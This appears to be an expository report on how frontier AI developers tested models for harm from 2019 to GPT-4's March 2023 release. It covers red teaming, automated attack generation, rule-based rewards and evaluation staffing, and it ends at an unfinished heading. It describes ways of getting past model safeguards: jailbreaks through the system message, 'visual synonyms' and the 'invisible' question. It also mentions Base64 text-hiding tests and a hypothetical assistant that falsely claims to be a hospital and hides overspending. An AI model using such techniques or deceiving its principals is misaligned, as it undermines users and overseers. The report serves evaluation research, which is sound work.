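# Frontier AI developers' internal safety evaluation capacity in early 2023

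## What it took to test a frontier model in early 2023

A frontier AI developer trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In early 2023 the main ones were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which merged DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind that April. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, these companies had nearly all the means of finding out whether such a model could do serious harm. Outsiders could test an unreleased model only if its developer gave them access, and the developer chose which version they tested and for how long.

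The choice of which version to test matters because a language model goes through many versions before public release, and results for one version may not hold for the next.

### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and after each error the training algorithm slightly changes the model's weights, its vast number of adjustable values. This takes weeks or months and, at today's scale, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

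Pre-training produces a base model, which can only continue text. Someone who types a question into a base model may get an answer or may get more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. To make the model more useful, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on chosen data to change its behaviour or draw out a skill. One form of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, with a chat window, filters and perhaps access to the web.

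Developers can save a copy of a model's weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. Bengio and colleagues describe developers alternating between further training and testing until the results satisfy them, so a company preparing a release has a series of checkpoints. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's published account of that model's risks, tests and safeguards, deals mainly with two: GPT-4-early, which had minimal safety training, and GPT-4-launch, the released version. OpenAI set the base model aside because its outside experts found that model hard to use.

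Some of GPT-4's properties changed much more than others between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the base model and the RLHF version did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the model's knowledge seems to have come from pre-training. Calibration got much worse, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy rising from 0.007 before post-training (the training stages after pre-training) to 0.074 after it. A well-calibrated model that puts 80 per cent probability on its answers is right about 80 per cent of the time. Refusals changed in both directions. An early version gave a general outline when OpenAI's staff asked how to make a bomb, but refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. A later version declined the first request and answered the second with a list of suggestions and a health warning.

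In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small public models on two sets of harmless question-and-answer data to measure how much safety scores can vary. They ran the training five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. With some extra runs, this produced 150 checkpoints. They gave each one 440 unsafe requests and used another model to judge whether it complied. Both datasets made the models more compliant with unsafe requests. In the widest spread, one model after four passes fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the seed. Even an unchanged checkpoint scored differently when they reran the test with the usual randomness in its answers.

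These models are far smaller than GPT-4, which may not show swings of that size. But with GPT-4 too, a tester cannot tell a real change from luck using one score from one checkpoint.

### Four kinds of test

Imagine a chemistry assistant that a developer wants to sell to schools. It answers pupils' questions, suggests experiments and orders supplies from a catalogue.

In red teaming, people or other models try to make a model fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a chemist might ask a school's AI assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and get a proper warning. She then claims to be writing a quiz, asks again in Welsh, spreads the question over five messages, and records which attempts work. External red teamers work outside the company and get early access to probe the model in their own field. Because they have no fixed script, they may find faults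 that nobody had thought to look for, but they can't tell the developer how common those faults are.

To compare versions of a model, the developer needs a quantitative evaluation, a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule that it can run repeatedly. It takes the chemist's best prompts, adds a few hundred more, including many harmless questions that the assistant should answer, and has a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) mark the replies. January's checkpoint might handle 81 per cent of the prompts properly, and February's 93 per cent. OpenAI built tests of this sort for GPT-4, covering hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, so that it could compare checkpoints quickly during training.

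A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something severely harmful, such as help to make a weapon, if someone tried to make it do so. Because the test measures ability rather than willingness, the tester wants a version of the model that seldom refuses. The tester connects it to tools and sees how far it can help a beginner get through a long laboratory procedure, with a harmless compound standing in for a dangerous one. One of OpenAI's red teamers did something close to this by linking GPT-4 to a literature search, a synthesis planner and a tool for checking whether a compound was on sale. The tester started from a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI reported that the combination found alternatives that a customer could buy.

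An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to use its capabilities for harm. For example, a tester might ask a model acting as a school's assistant to restock the chemistry cupboard on a £200 budget, and include a supplier that offers a discount to hospitals. The tester then checks whether the model falsely claims to be a hospital, and whether it reports or hides any overspending.

This report takes the terms "dangerous capability evaluation" and "alignment evaluation" from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). They describe what the tester wants to know, while red teaming and quantitative evaluation are methods that can be used to look for either a capability or a tendency. The two categories overlap slightly, since Shevlane and colleagues treat a model's resistance to malicious users as a matter of alignment. The distinction between them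 matters most when a model refuses a request. A refusal is evidence about how that checkpoint behaves, but the model may still have the capability, and the results of Fraser and colleagues suggest that a little further training, even on harmless data, can weaken its refusals.

### The six components of evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity here means the people, time, model access, compute, methods and authority needed to test a model for danger and act on the result.

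Testing a frontier model took people, time and access to the model. The people were the staff who designed and ran the tests and any outside specialists; OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts for GPT-4. The time available ran from the first version worth testing to the release date. Access depended on which version the testers got and what they could do with it. Sending prompts through a programming interface (an API) gave limited access. Fine-tuning the model or looking at its weights went deeper, and a company's own researchers could usually do more of this than outsiders could.

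Testers need a lot of compute, the chips used to run and retrain a model, to put hundreds of prompts to every checkpoint or to fine-tune a model to bring out a hidden skill. Compute also limits which versions they can test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that versions without safeguards are non-standard, may not be available by default, and require additional technical resources. These versions are also harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. Later versions show the product more accurately but leave less time to change it.

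Methods here are tests that measure what they claim to measure. Ahmad and colleagues found outside testers especially valuable where no reliable benchmark existed, as was the case for most severe harms in early 2023. The testers' findings could also lead to new methods. Red teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters, and OpenAI later built evaluations of whether one copy of a model could disguise a text and another recover it. This kind of red teaming takes considerable resources, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale.

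Authority is the power to make a result count, by changing a release, delaying it or stopping it.

A company can have plenty of five of these and still learn little about the model it releases. Suppose the maker of the school assistant hires forty excellent chemists and gives them six weeks with January's checkpoint. In February it trains the model further, so that the assistant can handle much longer documents and plan better. The chemists' report then describes a version the company won't sell. Something like this happened with GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the separate organisation METR, tested several versions for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources, but it could not fine-tune them and never had the final one. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had longer context and, in some cases, better problem-solving,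 both relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.

Or suppose the chemists do have the right version, and on Monday they find that it will talk a pupil through something it should not. The launch is on Thursday, and the manager who could move the date has already promised it to three school districts, so the finding may be written up without delaying the launch. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers against making firm promises to customers or investors about when a given model would come out, with this sort of pressure in mind. They also suggested that a safety evaluation team could be independent of the teams building the model and report directly to the company's leaders.

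### August 2022 to July 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to probe it that month. ChatGPT, which ran on an earlier model, opened to the public on 30 November. OpenAI tested GPT-4-launch internally on 10 March 2023 and released GPT-4 four days later, the same day Anthropic introduced its assistant, Claude. Google opened its chatbot Bard to some users later in March and announced the merger that created Google DeepMind in April. Shevlane and colleagues published their paper in May. In July, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to research on aligning much more capable systems, Anthropic released Claude 2, and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing before release.

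### Where the evidence comes from

The companies wrote most of the record. System cards are the fullest source on how a company tested a particular model, but they are selective by design. OpenAI stated that GPT-4's card was not comprehensive, that it had picked examples to illustrate particular concerns, and that image capabilities and custom fine-tuning were out of scope. A date or figure in a card is good evidence that the company was willing to commit to it publicly, but weaker evidence that the testing was thorough.

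Contributor lists are less likely to be slanted, because nobody writes them to make an argument about safety. At the end of the technical report, OpenAI listed its staff by task, with one person leading expert red teaming and two leading safety evaluations. Adding up the names under each heading would make the team look much larger than it was, because some people appear under several. Tyna Eloundou, for example, is listed under dataset contributions, model safety, refusals and capability evaluations, and as a co-lead for safety evaluations. The list also doesn't show how many hours each person worked.

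Research papers explain methods, often in more detail than a system card, but many describe what developers should do, which doesn't show that anyone did it. They are also not independent of the companies. The paper by Shevlane and colleagues had contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics and non-profit staff. Ahmad and colleagues wrote their account of red teaming from inside OpenAI, twenty months after GPT-4's release.

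Executives who testify to legislators answer questions on the record, but the legislators choose the subjects. Press reports are useful for dates. For example, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) appeared in *Fortune* on the afternoon of 14 March. For what happened inside a company, reporters depend on the people who will talk to them. Later accounts by former staff and directors can fill in what the companies left out, especially about who had the power to delay a release, but these people may have forgotten things and sometimes have a grievance.

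OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety, so there is no published total from which to estimate the share of its chips that went to safety testing. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues found that the public and policymakers still knew little about how developers evaluate most of the leading models.

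## How the laboratories tested models before GPT-4, 2019 to 2022

By August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all tested language models for harm, but they had built up different skills. OpenAI had practised mostly on models it was about to release. Anthropic and DeepMind, which was still separate from Google Brain, had worked on research chatbots, where they could collect thousands of attacks and count how many succeeded.

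### Releasing a model in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, and later the versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. The full release took nine months, while OpenAI's staff and outside partners continued their research.

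OpenAI published the two largest versions of GPT-2 partly because it had found little evidence of misuse. It also cited what it had learned from its partners and about good uses of the model. The lack of evidence was weak support, since people who use a model to write fake emails have good reason to hide it, and how people use a small model is an imperfect guide to how they will use a larger one. Still, GPT-2 is a clear case of authority in the sense used here, because OpenAI held back a finished model for months over what people might do with it.

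Outsiders disagreed about whether staged release was sensible. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues described it as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. They wanted independent auditors to examine models between stages, but recognized that auditors who published unflattering results might lose their early access, so they proposed that a neutral board decide who got access. In early 2023, developers still decided this themselves.

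Staging a release also depends on keeping the unreleased version private. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted machines, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### Hazard analysis and outside experts at OpenAI

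OpenAI made preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and for Codex, a model that writes computer code. According to Ahmad and colleagues, later external red teaming built on these assessments.

For Codex, OpenAI borrowed hazard analysis from safety engineering, the discipline that studies how things like aircraft and chemical plants fail. An analyst lists the harms a system could cause and looks for the conditions, or risk factors, that could lead to them. For example, a programmer at a pharmacy might ask Codex for a function that calculates children's doses and get code that runs without errors but treats pounds as kilograms. The harm is an overdose, and one risk factor is that the code looks right, so a busy programmer may not check it.

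OpenAI published its main findings alongside Codex, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and later set out the method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). Analysts first evaluate what the model can do. They use the results to look for hazards in a particular setting, such as an API through which customers request code, and then assess which risks deserve priority. The method begins with capabilities, so it was probably the closest any of the three companies had come to a dangerous-capability evaluation. But a human expert had to interpret and classify the model's outputs, and this took so much effort that OpenAI could hardly have repeated the analysis on every checkpoint. The published findings were also mostly about research versions of Codex, and customers got later models descended from them.

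OpenAI's first external red team tested DALL-E 2, an image generator that it launched in 2022. The company chose testers for their expertise in particular fields, and they examined harms including bias, harassment, misinformation and breach of copyright. They found that they could get past the defences against sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system. OpenAI therefore had experience of working with outside testers before GPT-4 was ready to test, though on a system that made pictures.

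### A model that attacks another model

Human attackers are expensive, and they only try what occurs to them. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, February 2022) describes an attempt by a team of nine at DeepMind to automate the attacks. The team targeted Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, which they made behave like a chatbot by placing a hand-written introduction before each conversation.

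The attack had three steps:

1. Another copy of Gopher wrote the questions. The researchers gave it the words "List of questions to ask someone", followed by the number 1, and it continued the list. They sampled from it until they had half a million different questions.
2. The chatbot answered each question.
3. A classifier scored each answer for offensiveness. This was a smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots.

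The classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7 per cent. Most of the questions were ordinary small talk, and only about 2.3 per cent were offensive, so the chatbot could be rude without provocation.

The team then trained the attacking model to do better, rewarding it when the classifier gave a high probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive. A model trained like this may find one question that works and repeat it for ever, so they added a penalty for drifting away from how the model originally wrote. The training minimised

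α × (drift penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss),

where a smaller α let the attacker drift further. At α = 0.3 its questions got an offensive reply more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of them contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked so well. At α = 0.4 the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human attackers.

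The team could look for other faults by changing the opening prompt and the detector. To find leaks of training data, they searched the half-million answers for any run of 13 words that also appeared in the training text. They found 1,709 answers with such a run, and in 821 of them the run appeared only once in the training text. When they had the attacker ask for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and the chatbot sometimes gave a hospital's or a private person's number as its own. Some of the faults could be fixed directly. For example, one of the chatbot's jokes, about dyslexic people, occurred 546 times in the training text, and the developers could delete it before training the next model.

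Perez and colleagues also explained why a company's own red team has an advantage over outside attackers. It can send as many queries as its chips allow, while customers face limits. It can use the model's internal workings and search the private training text, which the leak test required. It can also fix a fault before anyone else finds it. The researchers noted that a company could lift its query limits for outside red teams.

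Automated red teaming depends on a classifier to detect failures. Perez and colleagues warned that a classifier trained to detect hate speech will not flag misinformation, and they recommended using the method to complement manual testing.

### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind's Sparrow project used both. Sparrow was a research chatbot with 70 billion parameters that could search the web and quote evidence for its answers. Four of the nine people behind the Gopher study worked on it. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues reported the results in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* in September 2022, a few weeks after GPT-4 finished training.

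Earlier projects had mostly asked people whether a reply was harmful in general. The Sparrow team wrote 23 specific rules, which forbade things like threats, stereotypes, conspiracy theories and pretending to have a body. The team drew on published research about harmful language and, for the rules on medical, legal and financial advice, consulted a legal expert inside the company. To test the model, a paid participant saw one rule, tried to steer a conversation so that Sparrow would break it, and then judged whether it had. The team called this adversarial probing and gathered 14,576 such conversations from many versions of the model. In the ratings used for training, the violation rate ranged from 8 per cent for the rule against legal advice to 41 per cent for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions.

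The team used the ratings to train a second model to estimate the probability that a conversation broke a given rule, and made its estimates part of the reward in training Sparrow. They also added hostile questions to the training, written by a language model as in the Gopher study. Participants then tried to make the finished Sparrow break 18 of the rules, and it broke the targeted rule in 8 per cent of conversations.

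The training did not help on five of the rules in that average, which were those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues thought one reason was that they had collected less data on these rules, to protect the participants from distressing material. Web searches also turned up pages that seemed to support a bad answer. The 8 per cent figure also covers only what can be seen in one conversation. On a test of stereotypes in question answering, the training raised Sparrow's average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means the model always gives the stereotyped answer.

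Glaese and colleagues tested whether narrow rules were useful. They asked some participants to get Sparrow's untrained predecessor to break one specific rule and others to get it to say anything harmful, then had two people rate every conversation against all the rules. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. Still, the general instruction turned up at least 19 conversations with harms that none of the specific rules covered, involving misinformation or dangerous information. The researchers wrote that their rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use.

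### Thirty-nine thousand attacks at Anthropic

Anthropic's study, also from September 2022, was the largest of these human red-teaming exercises. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker held short conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one, which also gave Anthropic training data. The workers made 38,961 attacks in all and rated their own success from 0 to 4.

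Anthropic built four types of assistant in three sizes to see whether larger models are easier or harder to attack. The workers attacking them didn't know which of the twelve models they had.

| Type of assistant | How it worked | Attacks at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters | Harmlessness score as size grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Base model shown one sample conversation | 1,151; 2,587; 1,414 | Flat |
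| Prompted | Base model shown 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | 2,044; 2,174; 17,739 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | Prompted model wrote 16 replies and the worker saw the two least harmful | 1,445; 1,263; 1,273 | Flat |
| RLHF | Prompted model trained further on human preferences | 2,498; 2,292; 3,081 | Improved |

Anthropic trained a separate model on the workers' choices to produce the harmlessness score in the table. This model scored every reply, and the researchers kept the worst score in each conversation. By this measure, larger RLHF assistants were harder to attack. Showing a model sample conversations made no clear difference to how hard it was to attack, though Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested this was an effective safeguard. The assistant that used rejection sampling was the hardest to attack at every size, but often because it avoided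 the question.

The RLHF result is weaker than it looks because Anthropic had trained those assistants to raise the same score it then used to judge them. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that low harm by this measure was to be expected. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size for any type of model. People also didn't agree well about what counted as a successful attack. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

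The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. About 80 per cent came from roughly 50 workers, and some workers saved time with a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Anthropic's own staff got the RLHF model to play a nasty character by asking it to, a type of attack missing from the crowd's data.

Ganguli and colleagues are unusually open about what the work cost. They paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 and estimated that engineers' time and computing would raise the total at least tenfold, which puts it at $600,000 or more. The team had to look outside the company for advice on protecting people who read disturbing material all day, so it interviewed professionals who had done that job at large technology companies. They described the project as done in isolation and released the data so that others could learn from it. One of the Anthropic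 authors, Ethan Perez, knew the automated approach because he had led DeepMind's Gopher study.

### Harms that anyone can recognise

All of these large-scale tests relied on judges with no special knowledge. Crowdworkers, and classifiers trained on their opinions, can tell that a reply is insulting but not whether instructions for making a nerve agent would work. Ganguli and colleagues encountered this problem when workers asked for directions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine. The researchers did not know whether the workers had the expertise to evaluate the answers, and suggested bringing in organisations that specialised in such subjects.

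The companies learned about a narrow range of risks from these tests. Reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks in Anthropic's study by topic, and the most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Terrorism was among the less common. The models' training data included Python code, but nobody in the study asked for a program to attack a computer system. None of the 23 rules for DeepMind's Sparrow dealt specifically with weapons or hacking. One rule barred Sparrow from claiming to have taken actions in the real world, such as sending an email, because it could only talk and search the web and the claim would be false. None of this work tested whether a model could carry out a long task unaided.

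The tests suited the chatbots of 2022, whose most likely faults were rudeness, bias and made-up facts. But a model could pass every one of them and still be able to help someone make a weapon. To check for that, a company needed people who could recognise a correct answer in a dangerous field, and the companies had little experience of such testing. OpenAI had recruited specialists for DALL-E 2 and used experts to analyse Codex. It took a similar approach with GPT-4, this time seeking expertise in the natural sciences, cybersecurity and a model's ability to act on its own.

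Later methods combined human and automated testing. Ahmad and colleagues described how OpenAI had come to use specialists to find problems by hand, then models to generate many more prompts from their examples, and sometimes classifiers to grade the answers. Anthropic soon had models write entire evaluations. These methods kept the basic routine of the Gopher study, in which one model generated test cases and a classifier graded the replies, but human testers could now supply the starting examples.

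## OpenAI's testing of GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI hired specialists to test GPT-4, as it had for DALL-E 2, and ran automated tests. It also trained the model against written rules, much as DeepMind had done with Sparrow. This work lasted from August 2022, when training ended, to the model's release on 14 March 2023. OpenAI has described its methods in some detail but has disclosed much less about how many people did the work and how long they spent on it. The best evidence on both is the credits it published with the model and what testers told reporters.

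### Six months, or seven, or eight

OpenAI has given the length of this work as both six and eight months. In its launch post, it described six months of "iteratively aligning" the model (quoted in Willison, 2023), and it used the same figure on its product page. In the system card, it reported spending eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration.

The six-month and eight-month figures are both consistent with the calendar. OpenAI didn't give the day in August on which training ended, so the interval between the end of training and the launch was between six and a half and seven and a half months, and counting August and March as whole months gives eight. The six months probably refer only to the cycle of testing and retraining the model, which could not start until the first testers had reported. In the launch post, OpenAI also credited lessons from ChatGPT, which it released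 to the public on 30 November, so lessons from public use can only have come in the last three and a half months before the launch.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 in rounds. Its staff guessed which areas were riskiest, had people test them, revised the guess, and tested again as they added safeguards. The outside experts had access to early versions of the model, including GPT-4-early, and later to some versions with unfinished safeguards.

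In the system card, OpenAI dated only one test of GPT-4-launch, an adversarial test by its own staff on Friday, 10 March 2023. It released the model the following Tuesday. The staff had already tested several similar versions, so this was probably more of a final check than a first look. If they had found a serious problem, they would have had the weekend and Monday to deal with it or persuade someone to delay the release.

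### Seventy-five names

OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 name staff under dozens of headings. Four of these cover people who tested the model for harm or watched for misuse after release.

| Heading | Entries | Other work by someone on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and policy evaluations | 24 | Raul Puri led engineering for the model's image features |
| OpenAI adversarial testers | 64 (62 people, since two appear twice) | Tomer Kaftan led the infrastructure that runs the model for customers |
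| Trust and safety monitoring and response | 9 | Cameron Raymond was also an adversarial tester |
| Non-proliferation, international humanitarian law and national security red teaming | 1 | Sarah Shoker, the only name, also worked on forecasting |

These 98 entries represent 75 people, assuming that the tester listed as "Janko" is Janko Altenschmidt from the monitoring group and that Sam and Samuel Wolrich are the same person. Thirteen of the 24 evaluators were also adversarial testers.

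The people credited with adversarial testing did not necessarily work on it full time, and they included system administrators and people who worked on the training hardware. Six people had titles that put them in charge of expert red teaming or a group of safety evaluations: Lama Ahmad for red teaming, Tyna Eloundou and Kai Xiao for safety evaluations in general, Michael Lampe for privacy, Shengli Hu for images, and Pamela Mishkin for economic effects and users' overreliance on the model. Some of them had other duties too. The number of people who did little except test GPT-4 for danger was probably closer to six than to 75, but this is a guess based on job titles.

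OpenAI staff changed the model in response to what the testers found. OpenAI credited 26 people with model safety and 14 with refusals, and many names again appear on more than one list. Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang, who jointly led that work, were also among the evaluators and the adversarial testers. Having the same people find and fix faults gets results into training quickly, but it also means that some of the people judging the fixes had made them.

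### The outside experts

OpenAI said it engaged more than 50 outside experts, but its acknowledgements name 41, and it didn't explain the difference. Some experts may have preferred to stay anonymous, and the total may include staff of the Alignment Research Center, which the acknowledgements don't list. OpenAI also said the experts' participation did not mean they endorsed its plans to deploy the model.

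The experts came from thirteen fields: fairness, alignment research, industry trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose the fields based partly on problems with earlier models and on what users seemed to want to do with the new one. It chose people for their research or experience and acknowledged that this favoured the highly educated, people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

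*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a *Financial Times* article based on interviews with more than a dozen testers, gives the fullest account of the testing from their side. The testers included a community college writing teacher, a computational chemist, a doctoral student who studied hate speech, and Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester. Gollo told Murgia that when he asked about particular groups, the model sometimes answered like a prejudiced white person. Roya Pakzad, a human-rights researcher, tested it in English and Farsi. She found more invented names, numbers and events in Farsi, and stereotypes about marginalised communities even in later versions. OpenAI could easily have missed the difference between the languages if it had recruited only testers who spoke only English.

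Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Lauren Kahn, who studied how AI might raise the risk of accidental war, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she spent about 10 hours testing the model directly (*What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, 2023).

Fifty people at those rates would have given OpenAI between 500 and 2,000 hours of testing, at most about one person's working year, for $50,000 to $200,000. This estimate is rough because it applies what a dozen or so people remembered to the whole group, and it leaves out the staff who recruited the experts and read their reports. The cost is of the same order of magnitude as the $60,000 or more that Anthropic had paid its crowdworkers. OpenAI got far fewer attacks for the money, but its testers could judge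 whether answers in their own subjects were right.

In ten hours, an expert can find out that a model will explain something it should not, but will hardly have time to try the same request in many forms or recheck every new version. Still, short stints seem to have suited OpenAI, which later told applicants to its standing network of red teamers that even five hours in a year would be valuable.

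### From an expert's question to a refusal

OpenAI published one expert's test prompt with the responses of an early version of GPT-4 and the version released on 14 March. The prompt was about a new way of making a dangerous chemical at home with simple ingredients and kitchen equipment, and it ended by saying that the procedure followed, in words that anyone could understand. The natural continuation was the procedure itself, and the early version wrote it, with steps and a chemical scheme that OpenAI removed before publication. The released version apologised and declined.

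The steps in between have to be inferred from OpenAI's descriptions of its general method. First, someone had to decide whether the answer broke a rule. Ahmad and colleagues called this a key challenge after any red-teaming campaign, because testers also find behaviour that no existing policy covers. The company must then write a new policy or change how it wants the model to behave. The chemical request was an easy case because it fell under illicit advice.

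OpenAI could then add the expert's prompt to the quantitative evaluations it ran on successive checkpoints. Classifiers and human reviewers marked the replies, so the check could be repeated without a chemist.

The prompt could also help retrain the model. OpenAI collected extra training data to make GPT-4 better at refusing requests about dangerous chemicals. Earlier models trained with ordinary RLHF had sometimes given criminal advice and sometimes refused or hedged on harmless requests. OpenAI partly blamed its instructions to the raters, which had not always specified what a good answer looked like.

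It therefore added what it called rule-based reward models. These were copies of GPT-4 acting as classifiers, with written instructions but no worked examples. Each one received the model's reply, a rubric written by people and, in some cases, the user's prompt. For a harmful request, the rubric might ask the classifier to sort the reply into one of four groups:

- a refusal in the style OpenAI wanted
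- a refusal in the wrong style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- a reply with forbidden content
- a safe reply that did not refuse

The label then affected the reward that GPT-4 received in training. On harmful prompts OpenAI could reward refusals, and on a separate set of prompts known to be safe it could reward answers. OpenAI described the rule-based part as an additional signal with its own weights, which suggests something like

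total reward = preference score + w × rule score,

where the preference score estimates how much human raters would like the reply and w sets how much the rules count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fluent recipe for the chemical has a preference score of 3 and a plain refusal has 2, because raters tend to like helpful answers. The rule score is −1 for the recipe and +1 for the refusal. If w is 0.25, the recipe earns 2.75 and the refusal 2.25, so training still pushes the model towards the recipe. If w is 1, the refusal wins by 3 to 2. A very large w would make the raters' preferences almost irrelevant, and the model could learn to satisfy the rubric with stiff, unhelpful replies. OpenAI mentioned computing the best weights as one of its improvements.

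OpenAI noted that the technique was related to DeepMind's work on Sparrow and on automated red teaming. The Sparrow team had needed thousands of rated conversations to train a model to recognise broken rules. GPT-4 could apply a written rule, so OpenAI's staff could change what they rewarded by rewriting a rubric, which made it much less work to act on a tester's report.

The classifier and the model in training were both GPT-4, so they could miss the same dangers. If the model failed to identify an obscure compound as dangerous, the classifier might also miss it and mark the answer as safe. A chemist would catch the mistake if shown the reply. The method therefore worked best for harms that GPT-4 could already identify, and OpenAI still needed experts to look for the others.

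### Refusals, toxic text and made-up facts

In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to respond to requests for forbidden content. On sensitive requests, such as questions about medicine or self-harm, it followed OpenAI's policies 29 per cent more often. OpenAI also used RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings from the web, to test whether the models would continue them offensively. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

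These are large improvements, but the first is relative to GPT-3.5. For every hundred forbidden requests that GPT-3.5 answered, GPT-4 would have answered about 18, which doesn't mean that GPT-4 refused 82 per cent of all forbidden requests. OpenAI showed the underlying rates only as bars on a chart, and it published no score that GPT-4 had to reach before release.

OpenAI also focused its tests on the areas where it was training the model to improve. This is a sensible way to check whether the training is working, but the results are a poor guide to other areas. Anthropic's study had a similar problem, since Anthropic judged its RLHF assistants by a score it had trained them to raise.

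A count of forbidden answers also gives a rude joke the same weight as working instructions for a weapon. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5, so each forbidden answer it gave could be more useful to someone with bad intentions.

The refusal scores are also a weak guide to how well GPT-4 resists people determined to get around its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat a model's training, could still make GPT-4 break its rules. One method was to put hostile instructions in the system message, the text a developer uses to set up the model before the user types anything. OpenAI therefore advised combining the training with monitoring after release, which was the job of the nine-person monitoring group.

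It is also not always obvious what counts as a refusal. OpenAI published replies from two versions of GPT-4 to a request for an antisemitic statement that Twitter wouldn't remove. GPT-4-early's reply suggested euphemisms. GPT-4-launch's reply began like an objection but then stated, in the first person, a dislike of people who follow Judaism. A crude classifier might have labeled this reply a refusal because it has the tone of one.

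OpenAI also tested accuracy, and treated invented facts as a safety problem because people come to rely on a model that is usually right. Staff collected replies that had been reported as untrue in real use, wrote correct versions where they could, and compared new answers with those. GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher on this test than the latest GPT-3.5 model. A second test checked whether the model added things that weren't in a text it had been given, and GPT-4-launch scored 29 points higher. OpenAI used GPT-4 as a classifier for the second test, alongside human reviewers.

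On TruthfulQA, a public test built around popular misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than the GPT-3.5 base model, and most of the improvement came from RLHF. But OpenAI had not checked whether its RLHF data contained questions from the test, so part of the gain could come from memorization. Checking would have meant comparing two sets of text, which takes few resources compared with training a model. The omission suggests that the evaluators were short of time or did not think this result important.

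At launch, OpenAI published OpenAI Evals, its framework for automated tests, so that anyone could report GPT-4's shortcomings. OpenAI hoped the reports would guide further improvements. Outsiders could now use much the same kind of tool as OpenAI's staff, but only on a model already on sale.

### Nathan Labenz's account

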